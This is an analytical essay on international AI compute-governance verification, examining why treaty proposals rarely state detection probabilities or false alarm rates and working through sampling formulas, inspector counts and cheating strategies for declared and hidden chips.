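# Why AI compute verification proposals seldom state detection probabilities

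## What a detection probability is and what it depends on

Several research groups have proposed that governments limit the computing power, or "compute", that anyone may use to develop advanced AI. An agreement to do this would set a compute threshold above which its rules apply. The threshold can refer to the total computation in a training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It can also refer to the speed of the hardware, measured in FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a stated size, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Other plans would pause frontier development altogether. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a plan in which the United States and China each declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data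 centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

Chips and data centres are the natural things to watch. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives the usual reasons: frontier AI needs large amounts of compute, the hardware is bulky enough to notice, governments can withhold it, inspectors can count it, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms have none of these advantages, since anyone can copy them. However, Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that harmful and harmless models train on the same machines and differ at most in code and data, so an inspector who has found a data centre still does not know what it is being used for.

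The proposals describe at length the violations that monitoring must catch, such as undeclared training runs, hidden data centres and diverted chips. Few state how likely inspectors would be to catch one, or how often they would accuse an innocent party. A government deciding whether to sign would want both figures.

### Declared and hidden compute

Monitoring involves two tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking what parties report from searching for what they leave out. Declared compute means the chips and data centres that a party has reported and opened to monitoring. The inspector knows where to go, and has to establish that the chips are all still there and have done only what their owner says. Hidden compute means the chips and data centres that a party has not reported, which somebody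 has to find before anyone can inspect them.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) instead divides violations into unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. The two ways of dividing the problem overlap, because a forbidden training run can use either declared or hidden chips.

Successfully verifying declared compute gives little assurance that hidden compute would be found. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how nuclear inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared sites under a system built around declared ones. The weapons programmes involved all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon, but Iraq's came close. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments should track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding data centres,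 partly because monitoring may not reliably detect secret ones.

### The four terms

The detection probability is the chance that monitoring reveals a specified violation, given that the violation occurs. It is easy to confuse with the chance that a party is cheating or the chance that a particular alarm is genuine. Unlike the detection probability, both of those depend on how common cheating is.

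The false alarm rate is the chance that monitoring signals a violation where there is none. A detection probability is of little use without it, because an inspectorate could catch every violator by accusing every party every year.

A detection goal, which the parties or their inspectors set in advance, specifies how large a violation monitoring must catch, how soon, with what probability and at what false alarm rate. Nuclear inspectors have had numerical goals for all four quantities since the late 1970s, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Such a goal can be stated briefly. For example, *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how to check satellites for nuclear warheads, sets a goal of finding a single warhead anywhere in a constellation with probability 0.9, at a false positive rate of 0.001.

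Measured performance means the detection and false alarm rates that a method achieved in tests on real or staged violations and on innocent cases. Designers can set a goal of 90% detection without running any trials, and the method may fall well short of it when tested. Neither figure determines whether verification is adequate, meaning that governments accept its level of assurance as enough to join and keep an agreement. That is a political judgement, which they could make with or without a number.

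### Size, time and the cheater's behaviour

"A 90% chance of detecting cheating" has no meaning until someone says what the cheating consists of.

The probability of detecting a data centre depends most obviously on its size, usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks odd for a building of its size, so satellites can mostly find it if nobody is trying to hide it. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container. A single detection probability for "hidden data centres" would average over cases that range from fairly easy to nearly hopeless. Detection also depends on concealment, and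 Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undiscovered facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a party is actively hiding them.

The time allowed matters because a discovery that comes too late to act on is of little use. Gan's definition therefore includes only findings that arrive within the response window, the period in which the other side can still respond to a secret advance. If findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month and the window lasts w months, the chance of at least one timely finding is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, the window is 12 months at the start of a pause but only 5.74 months two years later, because compute keeps growing and a cheater can catch up faster. As an illustration, if monitoring of a violation yields one finding a year on average, the detection probability falls from 63% at the start to 38% after two years, even though the monitoring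 hasn't changed.

A detection probability also depends on the threat model, which states who might cheat, by what general route, with what resources, and how much cheating would matter. The *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, distinguishes between abrupt diversion, where a state takes enough material for a bomb at once, and protracted diversion, where it takes the same amount in small portions over the accounting period. Inspectors use different activities to detect each. The glossary's examples of concealment include replacing diverted items with dummies and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. A data centre operator could try much the same with servers, which are easy to move.

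Shavit assumes a cheater who will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. Such a cheater studies the monitoring system and picks the method least likely to be detected. The relevant detection probability is therefore the one for that method, since an average over all methods would overstate the chance of catching the cheater.

### Sampling declared chips

The detection probability is simple to calculate for declared compute. Inspectors can check a random sample of chips from the register instead of examining every chip.

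Let f be the share of chips on the register that are in violation. One random check misses the violation with probability 1 − f. If the inspector makes n checks and each draw is independent of the others, all of them miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that at least one check hits is therefore

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Take an illustrative register of 1,000,000 chips from which the owner has secretly removed 10,000, leaving dummies in their place. The share f is 0.01. After 100 checks the detection probability is 63%, and it reaches 90% at about 230. (An inspector who never draws the same chip twice does slightly better than the formula, but with 230 draws from a million the difference is negligible.)

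This assumes that the inspector recognises a dummy on sight. In the IAEA's terms, a detection probability combines a selection probability, the chance of picking a defective item, with an identification probability, the chance of seeing that it is defective. If the inspector recognises a dummy only half the time, each check succeeds with probability 0.005 instead of 0.01, and reaching a 90% detection probability takes about 460 checks. An inspector who is unaware of this and stops at 230 checks will believe the detection probability is 90% when it is 68%. Shavit's formula for chip inspections has the same form, with an allowance for chips that were used in a forbidden training run but kept no record of it.

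The number of checks depends heavily on how small a violation the inspector wants to catch. The figures below are again illustrations, calculated for a register of 1,000,000 chips and a detection probability of 90%.

| Diverted chips | Share of register | Checks needed, every diverted chip recognised | Checks needed, half recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 22 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 230 | 460 |
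| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 23,000 | 46,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips diverted. Detecting a diversion of 1% takes 230 checks whether the register holds one million chips or ten million. But the parties to an agreement are likely to care about an absolute quantity, enough chips for a dangerous training run. Since 10,000 chips are a smaller share of a larger register, the same violation takes more checks to find as the world's stock of chips grows.

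The detection probability also depends on how much time has passed. If the inspector spreads the 230 checks evenly over a year, the chance of catching the diversion within three months of when it happens is only 44%.

The column for half recognition assumes that each failure to recognise a dummy is independent, so further checks can make up for it. That assumption is questionable. The cheater might instead have one method of faking chips, with an even chance that it fools the inspectors' instrument every time. The detection probability then cannot rise above about 50%, however many chips the inspectors check, because in half of all cases every check fails for the same reason. Only tests of the instrument against good fakes can show which description is closer to the truth.

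More basically, the formula assumes that the inspector can sample from every chip. If the 10,000 violating chips are hidden and never appear on the register, the inspector can't reach any of them, and the detection probability is zero for any number of checks. Shavit therefore pairs chip inspections with supply-chain monitoring, so that no party can buy chips and understate its total. The register would start with gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

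### Why false alarms matter

Anyone looking for hidden compute has to search many places instead of sampling chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly enough for 100 H100-equivalents. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 30,000 candidate sites and that 3 of them are hidden AI data centres in breach of an agreement. Suppose also that a screening method, perhaps satellite images combined with electricity records, has a detection probability of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, which is good by most standards.

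Suppose a test detects 90% of violations, has a 1% false alarm rate, and is applied to 30,000 sites, 3 of which are in violation. On average, it will flag 2.7 of the 3 violators and about 300 of the 29,997 innocent sites, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. A government that treated each alarm as proof of cheating would be wrong almost every time, and one that learned to ignore alarms would miss the real violations. For true alarms to equal false ones, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one innocent site in 11,000.

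Declared compute has the same problem in a less obvious form. If each check of a chip has a 1% chance of wrongly indicating tampering, an honest owner who undergoes 230 checks has a 90% chance of at least one false alarm, by the same formula used for the inspector's 90% chance of catching a cheat. A false alarm rate therefore needs to be given per check, per site, or per party per year. To keep an honest owner's risk at 1% across all 230 checks, the rate per check would have to be about one in 23,000.

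The usual remedy for false alarms is a second check. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* estimates at most about ten false positives and proposes sending an inspecting spacecraft closer to each of them. In the illustration with 30,000 sites, suppose that inspectors visit every flagged site and that the visits have the same 90% and 1% rates as the screening. About 3 false alarms then remain, along with 2.4 real violations. A government could handle a list that short, but producing it took about 300 visits, many of them perhaps on the territory of states that had done nothing wrong. The second check also lowers the overall detection probability from 90% to 81%, because both the screening and the visit must now detect a violation.

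The calculation again depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. A cryptocurrency mine runs day and night at a steady load and needs a lot of cooling, so it may well trigger both a satellite survey and an electricity survey. If both tests are prone to the same mistake, far more than 3 of the 300 false alarms would remain after the second test.

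## What the proposals say about confidence

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, chosen because they describe enforcement or verification in substantial detail. That makes these proposals a reasonable place to look for detection probabilities and false alarm rates.

Four of the eight proposals are plans for an agreement, and each specifies a maximum size for training runs: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The other four survey verification methods and do not specify a maximum: *Verification methods for international AI agreements* by Wasil and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) by Harack and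 colleagues, the report by Baker and colleagues, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by Scher and Thiergart.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in all eight proposals by purpose: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden compute. They list eight kinds of method for finding hidden compute: satellites, aircraft, monitoring of electricity use, geophysical sensors, cyber and signals intelligence, protection for whistleblowers, human sources and interviews, and tracking where AI researchers work. The last column of the table shows how many of these methods each proposal includes.

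| Proposal | Type | Training run it would prohibit | Kinds of method for finding hidden compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Plan for an agreement | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 0 of 8 |
| Scher and colleagues | Plan for an agreement | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 of 8 |
| Miotti and colleagues | Plan for an agreement | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 of 8 |
| Aguirre | Plan for an agreement | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 of 8 |
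| Wasil and colleagues | Survey of methods | Left open | 4 of 8 |
| Harack and colleagues | Survey of methods | Left open | 5 of 8 |
| Baker and colleagues | Survey of methods | Left open | 5 of 8 |
| Scher and Thiergart | Survey of methods | Left open | 7 of 8 |

Two of the plans state no detection probability. Al Ramiah and colleagues would cap chip production, restrict exports and send inspectors to known facilities. Aguirre would track chips from the factory, register their locations and build kill switches into them. Both plans could give a detection probability for a diverted chip, but not for a hidden data centre, because neither includes a way to look for hidden data centres.

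Koopmanschap and Barten find that the literature does not assess where verification breaks down as violations get smaller. This nearly implies that the literature contains no detection probabilities, because such an assessment would have to produce them, at least roughly. But a proposal could give a single figure for one size of facility, and tables of policies and thresholds would not show it. The comparison therefore makes it likely, but does not prove, that most of the eight lack a figure. The wording of the surveys by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart shows more exactly what authors write where they could have given a figure.

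### Standards in words

| Work | Standard in words | Detection probability | False alarm rate | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Prevent violations "with high confidence" | One measured rate, for a satellite image classifier | None given with it | None |
| Baker and colleagues | States could "become confident"; "90% credence" as an example | None | None | None, though they discuss how often to check |
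| Scher and Thiergart, main text | "Greater confidence" that the other party complies | None | None | None, though they aim to slow violations more than 100-fold |

None of these authors defines how much confidence is enough.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider the problem of declared compute solved when monitoring prevents violations "with high confidence" at every facility above the threshold. Their formal criteria for success are absolute: no monitored facility breaks the agreement, all new chips above the threshold enter monitored facilities, and no hidden facility above the threshold remains. These are sensible aims, but an inspectorate could never confirm the last one, because finding no hidden data centres could mean either that none exist or that it missed them. It could, however, test whether it meets a detection goal. A test team might disguise ten data centres of an agreed size,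 and inspectors would meet a goal of 90% if they found nine.

The proposal can do without a detection probability for declared compute because it has a fallback. If monitoring leaves doubt about what the chips are doing, somebody can cut the power to the whole facility. The proposal takes a similar rule from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, under which chips must be off where verification cannot provide assurance, and inspectors keep checking that they are. For new chips, the fallback is to halt production. This is a good argument that the parties could control known chips even if the sensors were poor. But someone still needs a standard of assurance to decide how much doubt justifies switching off a data centre that may be doing valuable and legal work. Hidden compute has no such fallback, because the parties cannot shut down a facility they have not found.

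The one measured detection rate in their paper concerns this search. They report that Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. The literature therefore contains at least one detection rate, though this one does not cover facilities whose owners are trying to hide them.

Scher and Thiergart define a verification mechanism as something that gives one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Even a method that raised the chance of catching a cheat from only 1% to 2% would meet this definition. They set a numerical target for the cost of a violation, but not for the chance of detecting one. Because they assume the cheater is a state with billions of dollars to spend, they want verification and enforcement to raise that cost by several orders of magnitude,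 for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long.

This kind of aim has some advantages over a detection goal. Engineers can estimate how much a restriction on chips slows training without knowing how skilled inspectors are. Slowing a violation also makes it easier to catch. For example, if a secret training run took three months and intelligence agencies had a 10% chance per year of discovering it, they would have about a 3% chance of catching it before it finished. If the run were slowed 100-fold, it would take 25 years, and the chance of catching it before it finished would rise to 93%. However, the 93% depends on the assumed 10% as much as on the slowdown, and Scher and Thiergart do not estimate any comparable chance of discovery.

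They also grade each mechanism High, Medium or Low for feasibility, not for how well it works. High means there is no major technical obstacle, and Medium means fewer than 200 experts could probably develop the missing technology in a year. They grade satellite imagery High but note that it is unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. They also give a High to self-reported evaluations, in which a developer publishes its own test results and nobody checks them, but add that this gives "very little confidence on its own". A government that chose its methods from those graded High could end up with a regime that was easy to set up but detected very little.

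### Confidence in compliance

Baker and colleagues come closest to setting a standard in two footnotes of their report. They write that an inspecting party will never be completely certain, and might, for example, regard 90% credence as sufficient. They also imagine it concluding that a party is 90% likely to be compliant.

These figures are illustrations, and neither is a detection probability. They describe how sure a government is that the other side is complying, which depends partly on how suspicious it was to begin with. Let p be the probability it gave to cheating before any monitoring, and d the detection probability. If monitoring finds nothing, and leaving false alarms aside,

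confidence in compliance = (1 − p) / (1 − pd)

A government that initially puts the chance of cheating at 50% needs a detection probability of 89% for a clean result to make it 90% confident that there is no cheating. If it initially puts the chance at 20%, it needs a detection probability of only 56%. If it puts the chance at 10%, it is already 90% confident and needs no monitoring to reach that level.

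A standard of "90% credence" could require excellent verification or none, depending on how much a party already trusts its rival. Two rivals could both agree to the standard while disagreeing completely about the equipment and inspections it requires. A detection goal avoids this problem because its meaning does not depend on trust, although trust will surely affect which value the parties consider adequate.

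Baker and colleagues say they assessed each mechanism on its probability of quickly detecting a violation by "a highly motivated major government", as well as on its frequency of false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed of setup and cost. They also interviewed 18 experts. One of their prepared questions was how likely it was that Nvidia had securely implemented a feature of the H100 that lets two parties run an agreed program without revealing their data to each other. But they report their results in words and don't put values on the probability of detection. For example, they write that there are reasons to expect that hackers could break existing versions of the H100 feature, and that whistleblower programmes have "unclear effectiveness", depending on how many accomplices a cheater needs and how loyal they are.

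### The weakest subgoal

The same report contains the most useful piece of reasoning about detection probability in either survey. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals, all of which an inspecting party must achieve:

- declared work really happened as declared;
- declared work complies with the rules;
- known data centres are not also doing large amounts of undeclared work;
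- there are no large hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips.

A cheater only has to get past one of these subgoals. One that wants to minimise its risk will choose the subgoal with the lowest detection probability, so the whole regime's detection probability is approximately that of its weakest subgoal.

Suppose the detection probabilities for the four subgoals are 90%, 95%, 80% and 30%. The average is 74%, but the cheater builds a hidden data centre, which inspectors catch only 30% of the time. Improving the monitoring of known data centres from 80% to 99% would not change that, so further effort helps only if it goes into finding hidden compute.

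If the argument's stated assumptions are wrong, the regime could do better or worse than its weakest subgoal suggests. One assumption is that nothing else pushes the cheater towards a riskier route. A hidden data centre might be so slow and expensive to build that a government in a hurry would misuse a declared one instead and accept the 80% risk. The regime would then do better.

The other assumption is that the cheater does not split its violation across several subgoals. Suppose it needs 10,000 chips and takes half from a hidden site and half from undeclared work in known data centres. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the smaller hidden site and an independent 60% chance of noticing the undeclared work, the cheater's overall risk of detection is 68%, and splitting was a mistake. But smaller violations may also fall within the sensors' margin of error. If the two chances fall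 to 5% and 10%, the overall risk is about 15%, half that of the best single route. Baker and colleagues note that splitting can raise or lower the risk, depending on the separate detection probabilities and how they correlate. They suggest adding a buffer. Inspectors could, for instance, look under each subgoal for violations half as large as those the agreement is meant to prevent. That would remove the advantage of splitting in the example, but inspectors would have to detect 5,000 chips instead of 10,000, which is harder.

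There is also an unstated assumption that the cheater knows which subgoal is weakest. It might not, particularly if the inspecting party keeps some of its methods secret. Baker and colleagues discuss this option elsewhere, and suggest withholding some details and publishing others so that experts can find flaws.

Within a single subgoal, by contrast, each added method raises the chance of detection, because a cheater has to evade all of them. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a violation and the layers were fully independent, the six together would catch it 88% of the time. With 10% each, they would catch it 47% of the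 time. The layers may also strengthen one another, since a state that tampers with chips needs people to do it, and those people may talk.

The calculation has a structure but no values for its inputs. The structure still gives some idea of which missing value matters most. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden compute "determines whether verification succeeds", which amounts to calling it the weakest subgoal. Baker and colleagues class satellites as merely supplementary for this search. They would use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and would also either track chips from the factory or build chips that block forbidden work. The technical options suit new chips better than the millions already sold. For the older chips, the detection probability of the whole regime may therefore depend mainly on the three methods that rely on people, all of which Baker and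 colleagues rate as having "unclear effectiveness".

### False alarms and deadlines

Baker and colleagues give no false alarm rate, but they explain how one kind of monitoring, called compute accounting, would produce false alarms. An operator declares all the work its chips have done, and inspectors check whether that work accounts for all the time the chips were running. If it does not, the operator may have used the remaining hours for something forbidden.

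The difficulty is that chips do not run at their theoretical peak speed. Useful work in AI training commonly reaches around 50% of the peak, and across all kinds of work utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%. The inspectors have to assume some level of utilisation in order to convert declared operations into hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

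If an honest operator's chips run for 1,000,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation but the inspectors assume 50%, the declared work accounts for only 800,000 chip-hours, and the operator appears to be hiding a fifth of its computing time. An operator that achieves 50% when the inspectors assume 40% can finish work that seems to need 1,000,000 chip-hours in 800,000 and use the other 200,000 for a secret project without causing a discrepancy in the inspectors' accounts.

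Assuming high utilisation casts suspicion on inefficient but honest operators, while assuming low utilisation makes it easier for efficient cheats to hide. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high utilisation and then reduce the false alarms by estimating what operators can achieve in practice and giving them technical help to reach it, perhaps with compensation. That seems sensible, but the parties would still have to choose how high to set the assumption. The choice depends on how many false accusations they will tolerate to catch a given amount of cheating, which a detection goal would have to specify.

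The proposal also describes how to respond to ambiguous evidence. An inspecting party could ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally permits, and then demand that some data centres shut down during the investigation. It could also impose partial penalties. This staged response makes a moderate false alarm rate more tolerable, since many alarms would require only an explanation from an honest party. The proposal does not specify how much suspicion would justify moving from one step to the next. The parties would probably want to agree in advance on the threshold for demanding that a rival shut down data centres.

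Baker and colleagues point out that most of their mechanisms could work faster if the parties paid for more frequent checks. Operators could submit declarations every few months or every few days, and the cost would rise roughly in proportion to the speed of verification. Saving a few hours may be pointless if political deliberation takes days. This analysis is a guide to costs, but it doesn't establish how quickly inspectors need to find a violation for anyone to be able to respond.

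### Surveys and agreements

There is an innocent explanation for many of the missing detection probabilities. Half of the eight proposals are surveys, which have a different purpose from treaties and mostly examine whether verification is possible at all.

Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. They included mechanisms that could at least plausibly meet their criteria, and stopped assessing and improving each one when further work looked like a substantial research project of its own. Scher and Thiergart call their own feasibility grades "preliminary, quick, estimates" and have low confidence in most of them. They chose three aims of verification (locating chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that tests of AI models are authentic) mainly to help lay out the range of methods. It would be unreasonable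 to demand a detection probability for a device that has not been built, when the regime it would belong to has not been specified either.

A survey also leaves open the size of the violation, which is needed to calculate a detection probability. Baker and colleagues write only of "thousands" of AI chips running for several months. They explain that a more precise definition might mislead readers into thinking that some particular quantity was especially significant. The same concern would naturally make them wary of giving a whistleblower programme a precise detection probability, such as 73%.

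This is only a partial explanation, even for the surveys, because they give rough numbers for other things. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing users' data for later checks would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing it, and that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart estimate how long nearly every mechanism would take to develop, despite their low confidence. Both surveys could have given rough detection probabilities with the same warnings. They may not have done so because prices and engineering projects have many precedents, while searches for deliberately hidden AI data centres have almost none.

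The four plans for an agreement could state a detection goal even before anyone has built the equipment, because a proposal to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP already defines the violation. If these plans do lack such goals, the type of document does not explain the omission.

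## The few analyses that give a number

At least three analyses give figures for detection. Two of them, a 2023 paper by Shavit and a 2023 nuclear case study by Baker, calculate how many chips inspectors must examine for a 90% chance of catching a violation. Shavit's paper is the starting point for much of this literature, and Baker's study adapts its equation. Both calculations apply to chips that inspectors can reach. The third analysis, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, concerns hidden compute. It estimates how much compute China could divert without giving the United States clear evidence.

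### Sampling for traces of a training run

Shavit proposes looking for traces of prohibited training runs on the chips used for them. Firmware, the software built into a chip, would copy the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the chip's memory at random moments and store a digital fingerprint of them. Inspectors would later examine randomly chosen chips and ask the owner to account for the training behind each fingerprint. One fingerprint from a prohibited run would prove the violation, so inspectors need to pick only one of the chips that took part.

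The size of the sample follows from the formula for sampling declared chips, with an allowance for chips that happened to store nothing. For a run that lasts one inspection period,

chips to inspect = log(1 − p) / log(1 − v × r)

where p is the detection probability that the inspectors want, v is the share of all chips that took part in the run, and r is the chance that a participating chip stored at least one fingerprint.

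Shavit gives an example with 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The steps are:

1. One such chip performs 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, so the run needs about 38,000 chip-days, or 1,270 chips for 30 days. That is 0.0127% of the stock.
2. A chip stores a fingerprint every ten days on average. After 30 days, 95% of the participating chips hold at least one, which leaves 0.0121% of the stock carrying evidence.
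3. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of these, inspectors must examine about 19,000 chips every 30 days, or 232,000 a year.

If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, about four per working day, the job takes 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

A cheater gains very little by using fewer chips for longer. If it ran 127 chips for 300 days instead of 1,270 for 30, each draw would be a tenth as likely to pick one of them, but the inspectors would make ten times as many draws before the run ended. According to Shavit, this improves the cheater's chance of evasion by less than 5%.

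Larger runs occupy more chips, so they need smaller samples. The figures below are Shavit's for a stock of 10 million H100s, again with a detection probability of 90%. The last column shows them as a share of the stock.

| Training run | FLOP | Chips to inspect per year | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2,430,000 | 24% |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 299,000 | 3% |
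| Projected model, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 77,200 | 0.8% |
| Projected model, 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 6,020 | 0.06% |
| Projected model, 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 58 | 0.0006% |

(The last row is slightly too high. The table appears to use an approximation that breaks down when a run occupies a large part of the stock, and the full formula gives about 43.)

The run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP needs 77,200 inspections here but 232,000 in the worked example, because the chips there are three times as fast and the run uses a third as many. Each inspection is then less likely to find a chip used in the run. Faster chips therefore add to the inspectors' work even if the total number of chips stays the same.

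The choice of compute threshold matters even more. Suppose there are 20 million chips as fast as H100s, close to the estimated number of frontier AI chips in the world today. Enforcing the threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in the plan by Scher and colleagues would then take about 1.5 million inspections a year and 1,500 inspectors. Enforcing the threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would take about 1,500 inspections a year and two inspectors.

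### What the 90% takes for granted

Shavit takes the 90% as an input and works out the sample inspectors would need to reach it. With half that sample, 116,000 chips a year, they would have a 68% chance of catching the run in the example, and with double the sample, a 99% chance. A government that found 90% too low could in principle reach 99% by hiring another 232 inspectors.

That figure assumes that inspectors can miss a violation only by chance. Every chip must have the same chance of selection, so inspectors need a complete register and have to choose the chips themselves. Serial numbers burned into the chips would let them confirm that the operator has presented the right ones and has not sold them. The sample also has to cover all owners together. If a government made ten firms each contribute a tenth of the chips used in a violation, an inspector who audited only one firm would be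 looking for a violation a tenth of the size. Shavit suggests treating the world's chips as a single stock, but expects this to be feasible only for the largest runs.

Some chips would remain outside the system. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit sees no straightforward way to distinguish that work from training. Until someone finds one, some chips will need an exemption from storing fingerprints, and the guarantee will cover only the chips that owners submit to monitoring. Owners had also bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to adapt or even locate them. Together, these chips set a minimum size for the training runs that inspectors can reliably detect.

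The 90% chance of detection also applies only to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example. Fingerprints from before a run reaches the threshold don't prove a violation, since the owner could still have stopped in time. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to enter half that figure into the formula, which would double the work to about 463,000 inspections a year. Shavit argues that missing runs that exceed the threshold by less may not matter much, because models improve only slowly with added compute.

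The 30-day limit starts when the run ends. By then the developer has the finished model and can copy it without being detected. Inspectors who want to intervene earlier can lower the threshold in the formula again, but this requires an even larger sample.

Finally, the formula assumes that inspectors never misread a chip. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would notice. If inspectors missed some signs of tampering, they would need a larger sample, as with dummy chips. The formula also has no term for false alarms. With 232,000 inspections of innocent owners' chips a year, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 23 false alarms.

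Shavit makes the simplifying assumption that the cheater's chips run at full theoretical speed, which overstates the sample inspectors need. At 50% of that speed, which is more usual, the cheater would need twice as many chips, and inspectors could detect the cheating with a sample half as large.

### The same formula with 2.5 billion chips

Baker uses a simpler version of the formula to ask whether inspecting AI chips would cost much more than inspecting nuclear material. This version leaves out the chance that a chip stored no fingerprint, which is negligible over a year. If the world has 2.5 billion chips that a cheater could use, and a serious violation takes 10,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. If the violation takes 100,000 chips, they would have to examine 58,000.

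The arithmetic is correct. A violation with 100,000 chips involves 0.004% of the stock, for which the formula gives 57,563 inspections. One with 10,000 chips involves 0.0004% and requires 575,646. The larger violation requires fewer inspections, which is easy to misread when both ranges appear in the same sentence.

The assumed stock has a large effect on the result. Baker chose a figure far above actual production to show that inspections would stay affordable even if the number of chips grew enormously. With 20 million chips instead of 2.5 billion, the same formula gives only 460 to 4,600 inspections a year. The assumed violation, however, is large compared with the training runs of the time. Baker notes that PaLM used about 6,000 chips for two months, or 1,000 chip-years, which is between a tenth and a hundredth of what the hypothetical cheater uses.

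The result also depends on the choice of one round of inspections a year. If an agreement required a 90% chance of detection each month, the formula would give twelve times as many inspections a year, or roughly 690,000 to 6.9 million.

Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year, so the work for AI would be between 0.4 and 4 times as large, although each item might take more or less time. For a 90% detection probability, the share of the stock that inspectors must examine is about 2.3 divided by the number of chips in the violation. For a violation of 10,000 chips, that is only 0.023%, regardless of how many chips exist. Even if every inspection put 100 chips out of use for a day, and AI chips produced all of the world's economic output, the interruptions would reduce that output by about 0.006%.

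Baker does not derive the 90% from anything either, and it seems to be a convention. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker calls a layer of verification "highly reliable" if it appears capable of detecting each attempted violation with at least 90% probability. Baker gives that rating to a combination of measures to keep chips from reaching undeclared locations, including instruments on chip-making machines, searches for undeclared machines, and inspections of declared chips.

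Baker calculated the first 90%, which applies to chips within inspectors' reach. The second 90%, for attempts to take chips out of their reach, is a judgement that such measures would work, which Baker supports with the good record of similar methods in nuclear arms control. The first figure is easier to check, but the second concerns the harder problem. Baker describes the cost calculations as back-of-the-envelope figures and warns against treating them as robust predictions.

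### How much compute China could divert

The most recent of the three figures comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. The plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. A supplement covers covert projects, because the agreement would fail if one party could build a dangerous system in secret.

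The supplement's main estimate is that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", as quoted by a reader in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research. This is an 80% interval, so the authors think there is a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it. In the scenario, the world has roughly 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is about 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 1.5 million.

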